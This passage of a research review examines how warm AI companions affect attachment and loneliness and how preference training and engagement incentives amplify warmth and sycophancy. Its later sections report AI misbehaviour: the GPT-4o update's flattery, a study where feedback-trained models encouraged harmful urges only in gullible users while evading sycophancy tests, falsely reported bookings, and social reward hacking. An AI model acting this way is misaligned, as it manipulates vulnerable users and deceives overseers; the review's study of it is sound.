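AI systems seemed 11 points more conscious to people who had talked to a warm model than to people who had talked to a cold one. The warm-model group was also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, although most participants in every group still doubted it. A single session had no such effect on these beliefs a month later. Memory and personal topics each added about 5 points to how conscious AI seemed.

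The 5-point shift is small, but it happened without any new argument or evidence about machine minds. Participants had used one program whose designers had turned up a setting, and some of them drew a conclusion about AI as a whole. Answers to public polls on whether AI deserves moral consideration therefore depend partly on the tone developers train their chatbots to use. It is unknown whether the shift lasts, because the researchers asked participants on the last day and then gave everyone reading material on the subject.

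### Who responded most

People who already used AI heavily were 11 points sadder at parting than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points more interested in future AI companionship. Religious participants and those from ethnic minorities also scored higher on several measures of attachment. Participants with poorer social health found the model slightly less engaging than others did, but were more likely to want AI companionship afterwards.

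Kirk and colleagues describe these groups as more susceptible, which may be too strong. They ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people reacted more than others to the combination of a warm model and personal topics, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Heavy users gave all the models higher ratings, including cold ones that discussed policy, so they may already have been more enthusiastic before the trial began. The trial therefore offers no evidence that lonely people, or any other group it examined, are especially vulnerable to warmth itself.

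### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide the people of most concern. If liking fell in one half of a group and sadness at parting rose in the other half, the averages would show both changes even though nobody had become dependent. So the researchers estimated each participant's trends in liking and sadness, and sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| Profile | Liking | Sadness at parting | Share |
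|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 44.8% |
| Decoupled dependency | Down | Up | 23.4% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 19.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | Up | Down | 12.7% |

The 23.4% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell fit the pattern that worries the researchers, but the figure is less alarming than it seems because it reflects only the direction of each trend. A person whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22 belongs in this group. Some people would also fit the pattern by chance. Sadness rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%, so if the two trends were independent, 29% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.425), more than the 23.4% who did. In most participants, liking and wanting moved in the same direction.

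The dependency profile was more common among people randomly assigned to warm models, with an odds ratio of 1.32. A difference between randomised groups can't be an accident of the sorting. Kirk and colleagues convert this difference into a "number needed to harm", which doctors use for side effects. It is the number of people who must receive something for one more of them to suffer the outcome, and it equals 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' risks.

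Converting an odds ratio to a difference in risk requires a baseline risk. A baseline of about 21% among people with cold models fits the published figures. Their odds are then 0.21 divided by 0.79, or 0.27. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.32 gives odds of 0.35 for people with warm models, which is a risk of 26%. The difference is 5 percentage points, so one more person shows the profile for every 20 who get a warm model instead of a cold one. The other two comparisons work the same way.

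| Comparison | Odds ratio | Implied risks | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm model vs cold model | 1.32 | 26% vs 21% | 20 |
| Personal topics vs policy | 1.22 | 25% vs 22% | 28 |
| Warm model and personal topics vs cold model and policy | 1.63 | 26% vs 18% | 12 |

The last row is the closest to how people use companion apps. With hundreds of millions of users, one extra case in 12 would mean many millions of people. But each figure is imprecise. If the five doses had equal numbers of participants, about 800 people used warm models and 800 used cold ones, and the true number needed to harm for warm versus cold models could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to about 120.

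The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. With two-sided tests, the results for warm models (p of about 0.02) and for the combination (about 0.01) would remain significant, but the result for personal topics (about 0.07) would not. This analysis was exploratory, though a further check supports it. When the researchers measured how far each person's wanting had outpaced their liking, instead of only counting directions, the gap was again larger under the companionship conditions, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations.

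"Harm" is too strong a word for the outcome, since a person with the profile liked the chatbot a little less each week and was a little sadder to stop. Participants had at most one scheduled conversation each weekday, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would lose control of their use, stay up late to talk or cancel plans. By the strict standard for addiction in the review that Dolan reported, the trial did not test for addiction. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), the summary of a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, nevertheless refers to "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues write of "early signals" and say that comparing these patterns with clinical dependence will take more research.

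### Related experiments

No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026, so the central result still comes from one team and one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which was well behind the best systems even at the time of the trial. A current model might be better company and hold people's interest for longer, which would weaken the pattern of fading appeal, or it might produce stronger attachment at the same dose. Of the other experiments that bear on parts of the result, the nearest in length is the four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It had 981 participants but did not vary warmth along a scale of this kind.

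The steering vector changed humour, feeling, self-disclosure and every other element of warmth at once, but another study suggests that self-disclosure matters. Kleinert (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after a deep conversation if they thought the AI was human, apparently because it disclosed more about itself. When people knew they were talking to an AI, they wrote shorter replies and felt less close, but some closeness still developed. Participants in the British trial also knew they were talking to an AI, so self-disclosure could account for part of the effect there. A developer who wanted a kind assistant that people don't become dependent on might start by having it stop talking about itself.

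The evidence on dependence is more reassuring. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a 2024 experiment in which Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini for personal and emotional matters, for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 carried on as normal. Those who used the assistants became more attached to them, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest increase, and it relied on participants noticing their own dependence.

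A 21-day trial that De Freitas cites tested for habit better than the British trial did, by checking what people did afterwards. The researchers asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People can keep up a habit without any attachment. The British trial ended on the Friday, so it doesn't show how the participants who were sad to lose Llama felt or behaved afterwards. They may have gone back to their ordinary lives and hardly thought of it again.

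## Effects on loneliness and human contact

The loneliest students gained the most from Kai, but the researchers did not measure whether those students became less lonely. In the British experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot did no more for people's social health than a month with a cold one.

Loneliness is the gap between the company people have and the company they want. A chatbot could reduce loneliness for an hour by feeling like company, but it could also increase it if people would otherwise have spent that hour with a friend. Studies of these possibilities have lasted from 15 minutes to a year, and the longer ones are generally less favourable to chatbots.

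### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants recruited online rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Some chatted with an AI companion, some chatted with another participant, some watched YouTube, and some sat alone without a device. Another group chatted with the same AI companion but believed it was a person.

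| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness by about as much as the stranger did, but groups of 54 and 46 are too small to detect anything except a large difference between the two. The stranger was also a fairly weak comparison, since they were only another person doing a paid online task. The companion ran on a version of GPT-3, so a current model might do better.

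How much relief people get depends on how the chatbot behaves. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and his colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when told to act as a caring companion and by 2.1 when told to act as a formal, task-focused assistant. It made no difference when limited to helping with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. A warm manner therefore brings more comfort in the short term, though it also made people in the British experiment sadder to stop.

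To test whether the relief accumulates, the same team had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The companion remembered details from earlier conversations. Loneliness fell by about six points during the average session, and after the first day the drops stayed roughly the same size. But loneliness also fell gradually among the people without a companion, perhaps because they found the daily questions supportive, and the gap between the groups did not widen. The conversations brought short-term relief each day, with no sign of a lasting gain.

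### A chatbot or a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) looked for a lasting effect in 296 first-semester university students. They randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students either texted another first-year student they didn't know, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

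Over a fortnight, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate, and by about 2% among both those who texted the chatbot Sam and those who kept a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). However, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

These results conflict less with the earlier experiments than they first seem to. De Freitas and his colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a conversation, while Li and her colleagues asked about loneliness at the end of the two weeks. Both teams found that a chatbot improves how people feel for a while, without finding that the improvement builds up.

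Li thinks Sam's weakness was that it gave students no chance to give anything back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. A simpler explanation is that a classmate can become a friend. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that after the study, 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch with that person and 37% had exchanged contact details, while 14% of Sam's users kept chatting with Sam.

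De Freitas objects that students in the human group had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered one conversation in the next. The first objection is more serious. A student who has seen their partner's face, and might run into them in the canteen, has something no chatbot could offer, so we can't tell from the trial whether the texting itself made the difference. The trial is still a fair test of the choice a university faces, because a university that paired up new students could introduce them too. The objection about memory is weaker, because memory made little difference to how people felt about the chatbot in the British experiment.

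Fisher has a different reservation, which is that the researchers told Sam it was "not a human peer", and a commercial companion with a personality and a life story might have a stronger effect. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Students are surrounded by people their own age, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

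There is a little evidence for that last idea. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. But Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group, and loneliness fell within a week even among De Freitas's participants who had no companion.

### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

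*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to test whether the form of a chatbot matters. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation. Personal conversations had prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", non-personal ones covered practical subjects such as budgeting, and open-ended ones had no set topic. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, or about 109 in each of the nine combinations. The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

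The conclusions of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed between versions. In the first analysis, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers had adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT. But participants chose how much extra time to spend after they knew which mode they had been assigned. A person who talks to a voice for ten hours may be quite unlike a person who types for ten hours, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. The latest version finds no significant effect of the assigned mode or type of conversation.

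With about 327 people in each mode, the trial could reliably detect differences as small as a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, so it counts against a large advantage for voice or text but doesn't rule out a small one. It can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely, because every participant used it. On average, participants were less lonely and saw less of other people at the end of the month than at the start, but either change might have happened without a chatbot.

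In the latest version of the paper, people who chose to use ChatGPT more did fare worse, whichever version of ChatGPT they had. In the earlier analysis, longer use was associated with more loneliness, less socialising and more dependence. The researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT but let them choose how much, so this pattern doesn't establish a dose-response effect. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. She spends more of her empty evenings talking to ChatGPT, and is lonelier at the end of the month than at the start. Her data would look the same as those of someone ChatGPT had made lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the beginning wouldn't solve this, because her loneliness started later. Heavy use might still do harm, but to find out, researchers would have to randomise the hours too.

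Any harm could also fall on a small group. In a companion study, OpenAI used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, such as affection or requests for support. Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never had conversations that the classifiers flagged. The top tenth had them regularly, and for a few people they made up more than half of all conversations. Over time, most heavy users changed little, but a small number had more and more emotional conversations.

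OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations with it, so the classifiers seem to detect real emotional engagement. The study doesn't show whether this engagement harmed them. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, a trial of 981 people would include about ten who were harmed, too few to change the average much.

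A survey that follows the same people for longer can at least show which change tends to come first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Psychological Science, 2026). Participants reported their loneliness and their use of chatbots for company, conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported such use in any one survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

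Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. This suggests a vicious circle, but both findings rely on a single question about isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

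Chatbot use may precede loneliness without causing it. Someone whose health is slowly failing might start using a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, and the illness could explain both. Folk and Dunn checked for major events such as breakups and house moves, which did not predict more chatbot use, but they couldn't check for every other possible cause. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

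De Freitas objects that neither the month-long trial nor the 12-month survey had a control condition without AI. A French trial in early 2026, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), included one. The researchers asked half the participants (12,365 adults in total, according to Osmonbekov) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone. They also rated their conversations with AI as pleasant, so enjoying a chatbot is poor evidence of benefiting from it.

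This trial is the best test so far of whether confiding in AI for a month helps ordinary adults, and the results suggest that it does not. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically clear harm could still be too small for any one person to notice. They also relied on participants to report how often they had talked to an AI.

The French trial also cannot separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of dwelling on feelings and concerns for part of every day, because the AI group started doing both. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and his colleagues had predicted that the conversations might either help people work through their problems or encourage them to ruminate. The results fit rumination, but people could ruminate just as well in a diary, and the trial had no diary group. In the Canadian trial,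 the chatbot and journal groups had similar results.

| Study | What researchers compared | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas's second experiment | A daily companion or only daily questions | 1 week | Lower just after a session, with no build-up |
| Canadian trial | A chatbot, a classmate or a journal | 2 weeks | Only the classmate reduced it |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Modes and types of conversation with ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
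| French trial | Daily personal conversations with AI or usual behaviour | 4 weeks | Higher with AI |
| Four-country survey | The same people at different times | 12 months | Use preceded greater isolation on one of two measures |

The sharpest conflict is between the studies in the first and fourth rows, which both had a group without AI but got opposite results. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because De Freitas measured loneliness straight after each session, while the French researchers waited until the end of the month. A person can feel less lonely after each session and still become lonelier over the month. The participants may also have talked about different things, since De Freitas's could chat about anything, while the French participants were told to discuss personal matters. The Canadian trial found no sign of harm from the chatbot, but it was far too small to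 detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

### Whether chatbots replace people

A chatbot could leave people lonelier by taking the place of friends and family. Shi and colleagues looked for early signs of this in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where participants said at the start and end whether they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations shifted these preferences less, by 5.4% and 9.5% respectively, and non-personal conversations hardly shifted them.

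This is compatible with the finding that the type of conversation had no significant effect, because that finding covered loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, while Shi and colleagues examined people's stated preferences. After a month of practice, Daniel, the hospital porter, might say he would rather tell ChatGPT about a row at work, but still see his brother every Sunday. The data would then show no change in his loneliness or social life. His preference might eventually affect whom he calls, or it might never change what he does, but four weeks is too short to tell.

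The shift in preferences is better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation at random. But preference was not one of the trial's four main outcomes. Shi and colleagues also attribute the change to routine conversation with "no special emotional design", which overlooks the third of participants whose ChatGPT had a deliberately engaging voice.

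People may change their minds about AI because conversations with it go better than they expect. In De Freitas's first experiment, participants who talked to an AI companion felt less lonely afterward than they had predicted. Those who talked to a person felt about as lonely as they had predicted, so they had no similar reason to change their view of people.

Some people already act on such a preference. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, a third of whom had at some point taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person. This is a form of displacement, but a teenager who asks a chatbot about a crush may still talk to friends about everything else. Some teenagers may also have had no one they trusted with the subject.

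The French trial comes closest to measuring displacement. Osmonbekov reports that people in the AI group ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. They typed for only a few minutes a day, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the difference. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, a chatbot that got Daniel to ring his brother might have the opposite effect from one that agreed his brother was unreasonable.

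Other evidence is weaker. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which students felt better but less inclined to socialise when they imagined using emotionally intelligent chatbots. Because the students only imagined this, the experiments are better evidence of what people expect of AI than of how it affects them.

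A survey by Crédoc, a French research institute, found that people who use AI as a friend, partner or source of psychological support have a more active social life than average but still feel lonely. This doesn't show that AI helps anyone's social life, because such use is common among people under 40, who probably go out more than older people anyway. The finding does suggest that many of these users have plenty of contact but lack something else, perhaps someone they can confide in.

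Most accounts of how AI companions could displace people assume that users get enough comfort from AI to stop seeking it elsewhere, or find people too unpredictable by comparison. De Freitas suggests that users may also turn away from people because they are caring for the AI. A companion that seems to have worries and needs can make a user feel responsible for it, and looking after it may leave the user with less attention for other people. He expects the risk to be greatest for adolescents and for elderly people who have lost a spouse or a pet to care for.

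This would partly address Li's complaint that students could not give anything back to Sam. If both researchers are right, a version of Sam with troubles of its own might have made the students less lonely but also less available to the friends who needed them.

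## Why training and revenue favour attachment

People can become attached to a chatbot even if no one at the company intended it. Developers commonly train their models on people's reactions to individual replies, and people tend to react well to warmth. If the company also earns more from users who keep coming back, it has little reason to reduce that attachment.

### How training amplifies a small preference

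Training on human preferences starts with comparisons. Suppose the model drafts two replies to Daniel, the hospital porter with the email about the rota. Both fix the email, but only one adds the sympathy that surprised him. A rater picks the reply they prefer. The developer collects thousands of such choices and fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through the formula

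P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

σ is again the logistic function, so a reward gap of zero means a probability of 50%. If the warm style wins 55% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Training maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

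The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the new model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the old model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

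Suppose the starting model used the two styles equally often, and β is 0.1. The odds of a warm reply become e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model replies warmly about 88% of the time, even though raters were nearly evenly split. The table shows how the result changes with the raters' preference and with β.

| Warm style wins | Warm replies at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
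| 51% of comparisons | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% of comparisons | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of comparisons | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

This calculation leaves out Daniel's long-term wellbeing. The rater only compares two replies, and in the British experiment warmth was most appealing in the first conversation.

Real training only approximates the exact solution, and developers also reward accuracy and safety, which may counteract the amplification. The result also depends on how often the model gave warm replies before training. A model that gave them 1% of the time would give them about 7% of the time after the same training. The amplification doesn't require a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons and is designed to reach the same solution.

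Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalised this result, proving that training makes a trait more common exactly when the starting model's replies with that trait tend to receive more of the exponential weight. To test whether agreeing with a user's mistake is such a trait, they took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

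Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on what raters reward. On most of these questions, the reward models scored the correction higher. But raters can't look up whether Hannah's friend Jo is really sick of her, as they could a fact, so they may favour agreement more often in personal conversations, though this experiment didn't test that.

### From paid raters to users' reactions

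Shapira and his colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it. Companies still have a good reason to collect such ratings, since paid raters are expensive and users provide feedback for free when they press buttons, send hearts and keep typing.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user wrote back. The chatbot, which was not retrained, drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of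 users who return, by more than 30%.

What a model learns depends on which reaction the company rewards. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They chose this reaction partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active a week or two later. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, a small absolute change from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

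Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so training on approval also taught the model to end conversations that weren't over. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies instead of 0.72%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. The training made the chatbot sweeter but less likely to keep people talking.

A later Meta project aimed directly at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" of engagement, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and its "depth", which reflects how much users interact with them. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team also used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes. The team tested each new version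 on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The exception was a version whose training had suited it to the reward model more than to real people. In 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then capped that share at 65%, and engagement rose again. The cap protected the company's target, but this doesn't show whether the target was good for users.

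Attachment is one way to increase engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. People who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to flirt, so the romance may not have caused the extra length. But if training rewards length, the correlation could be enough to make a model flirt more, because training reinforces replies that tend to earn more reward, whether or not they caused the extra length.

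The model can encourage attachment without planning a relationship. Nie and colleagues trained it on one reply at a time, whereas a bond takes weeks to form. The company selects for longer-term effects by keeping whichever version brings more people back over a week.

### Learning which users to please

Users differ in what they reward, and a model can learn to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whose background hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement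 to act on the urge.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, because the prompts in these tests don't usually seem to come from a gullible person.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a scenario about booking travel it made the problem subtler. The model began talking users out of the trip instead of falsely claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

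The experiment shows what training could do if some real users reward harmful encouragement, but it doesn't measure how many users do. It also used small models and conversations of only one or two turns.

Later work with real people has found milder effects. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to be cheerful and to say goodbye too early. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI to label each message in conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users who were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, and no one can tell from transcripts what a company trained its model to do. Distressed people also write different messages, which may call for different replies.

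In a four-week study of 110 people, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from events, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help. These changes would be unlikely in a chatbot tuned only to keep people talking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a real product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

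OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

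In the review before release, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

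By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

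OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so this is good evidence that training can produce a trait its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because the faulty version was in general use for only a few days. It also doesn't meet the definition of engineered attachment, because the company removed the behaviour instead of keeping it to increase engagement.

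### Social reward hacking

AI researchers use "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social and emotional cues to shape what a user wants and believes, in a way that earns short-term rewards but harms the user's long-term wellbeing. The rewards might be longer conversations, better ratings or more personal disclosures.

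By this definition, warmth alone isn't a hack. A kind remark that keeps a depressed patient coming back to a treatment that works earns the short-term reward and also serves the patient's interests. The same remark becomes a hack when it earns a good rating by confirming a belief that keeps the patient ill. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to know how the patient is doing months later, which ratings of single replies can't measure.

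Asking users doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kirk and colleagues point out that a relationship with an AI can change the preferences a person uses to judge it. If Daniel came to prefer ChatGPT to his brother, we couldn't tell from his answer whether he had discovered what suits him or had just got used to easy conversations.

Social reward hacking also needs no intent, and the researchers think it may be most worrying when it is unintended, because neither the user nor the company is looking for it. But some developers seem to welcome the result. The paper quotes Replika's chief executive, who said of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

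### What companies earn from attachment

Companion apps and general-purpose assistants commonly sell monthly subscriptions, which reward a company for keeping customers. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and loses 10% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If the app cuts that rate to 5%, the averages rise to twenty months and $200, so making people reluctant to leave brings in as much per subscriber as doubling the price.

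A flat fee doesn't reward long conversations, because the company pays for the computing power used in every reply. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and writes very little. The company needs people not to cancel, and in the British experiment people became sadder to stop even as they enjoyed the warm models less. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines the messages that some companion apps send when a user says goodbye, which directly try to delay the user's departure.

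Subscribers on the same plan all pay the same, but when an app also sells extras, such as clothes for a character or added features, a devoted user can spend far more than a casual one. If a small group of devoted users provides most of the income, the company has a financial reason to design the app around them. These users may also be the people with the fewest other relationships.

Companies that sell advertising can earn more when users talk longer and disclose more, because more messages create more chances to show an advertisement and a user who confides about a divorce or a debt is easier to target. Warmer models could encourage both. In the British experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that participants who talked to warm models felt about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information on a 100-point scale, where the average was already 68.

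A company that earns little may still pursue engagement, because usage is easy to measure and investors take it as a sign of future revenue. Companion apps do very well on usage. In a 2023 comparison cited by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, users spent about four times as long with Character.AI's characters as with ChatGPT.

Shi and colleagues argue that these incentives lead companies to train chatbots to be agreeable and flattering, but they do not measure this link, and the evidence for it is mixed. Chai and Meta have described optimising for engagement in their own papers. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blames a training signal rather than a revenue target, although it does look at usage patterns when it tests new versions. A company could also produce agreeable, flattering chatbots without considering revenue, by giving users the responses they rate highly.

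### Pressures in the other direction

The GPT-4o episode shows that reputation can outweigh users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, even though test users had liked it. Its flattery was obvious and embarrassing, and people shared examples of it. A chatbot that is only slightly too agreeable may never attract that kind of attention.

Lawsuits are another pressure. Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of young users have led to legal action and urgent changes in safeguards. But the threat of a lawsuit works best against severe harm with a clear victim, and someone who gradually stops phoning their brother is unlikely to sue over it.

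A developer that sells the same model to businesses and the public has a reason to keep it honest, because a firm that uses it to check contracts or write software loses money if it praises bad work. Han and colleagues' results suggest that making a chatbot lovable can conflict with making it useful, since their most lovable chatbot was also the least helpful. A company that sells only companionship has less reason to keep its model honest, and a developer that serves both markets can still give the model a different personality in each product.

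The incentives behind therapy chatbots also depend on who pays and for what. A health service that pays for each patient who recovers would want treatment to finish. If it pays the supplier for each active user instead, the supplier has the same reason to prolong use as a companion app's maker.

### Whether newer models flatter less

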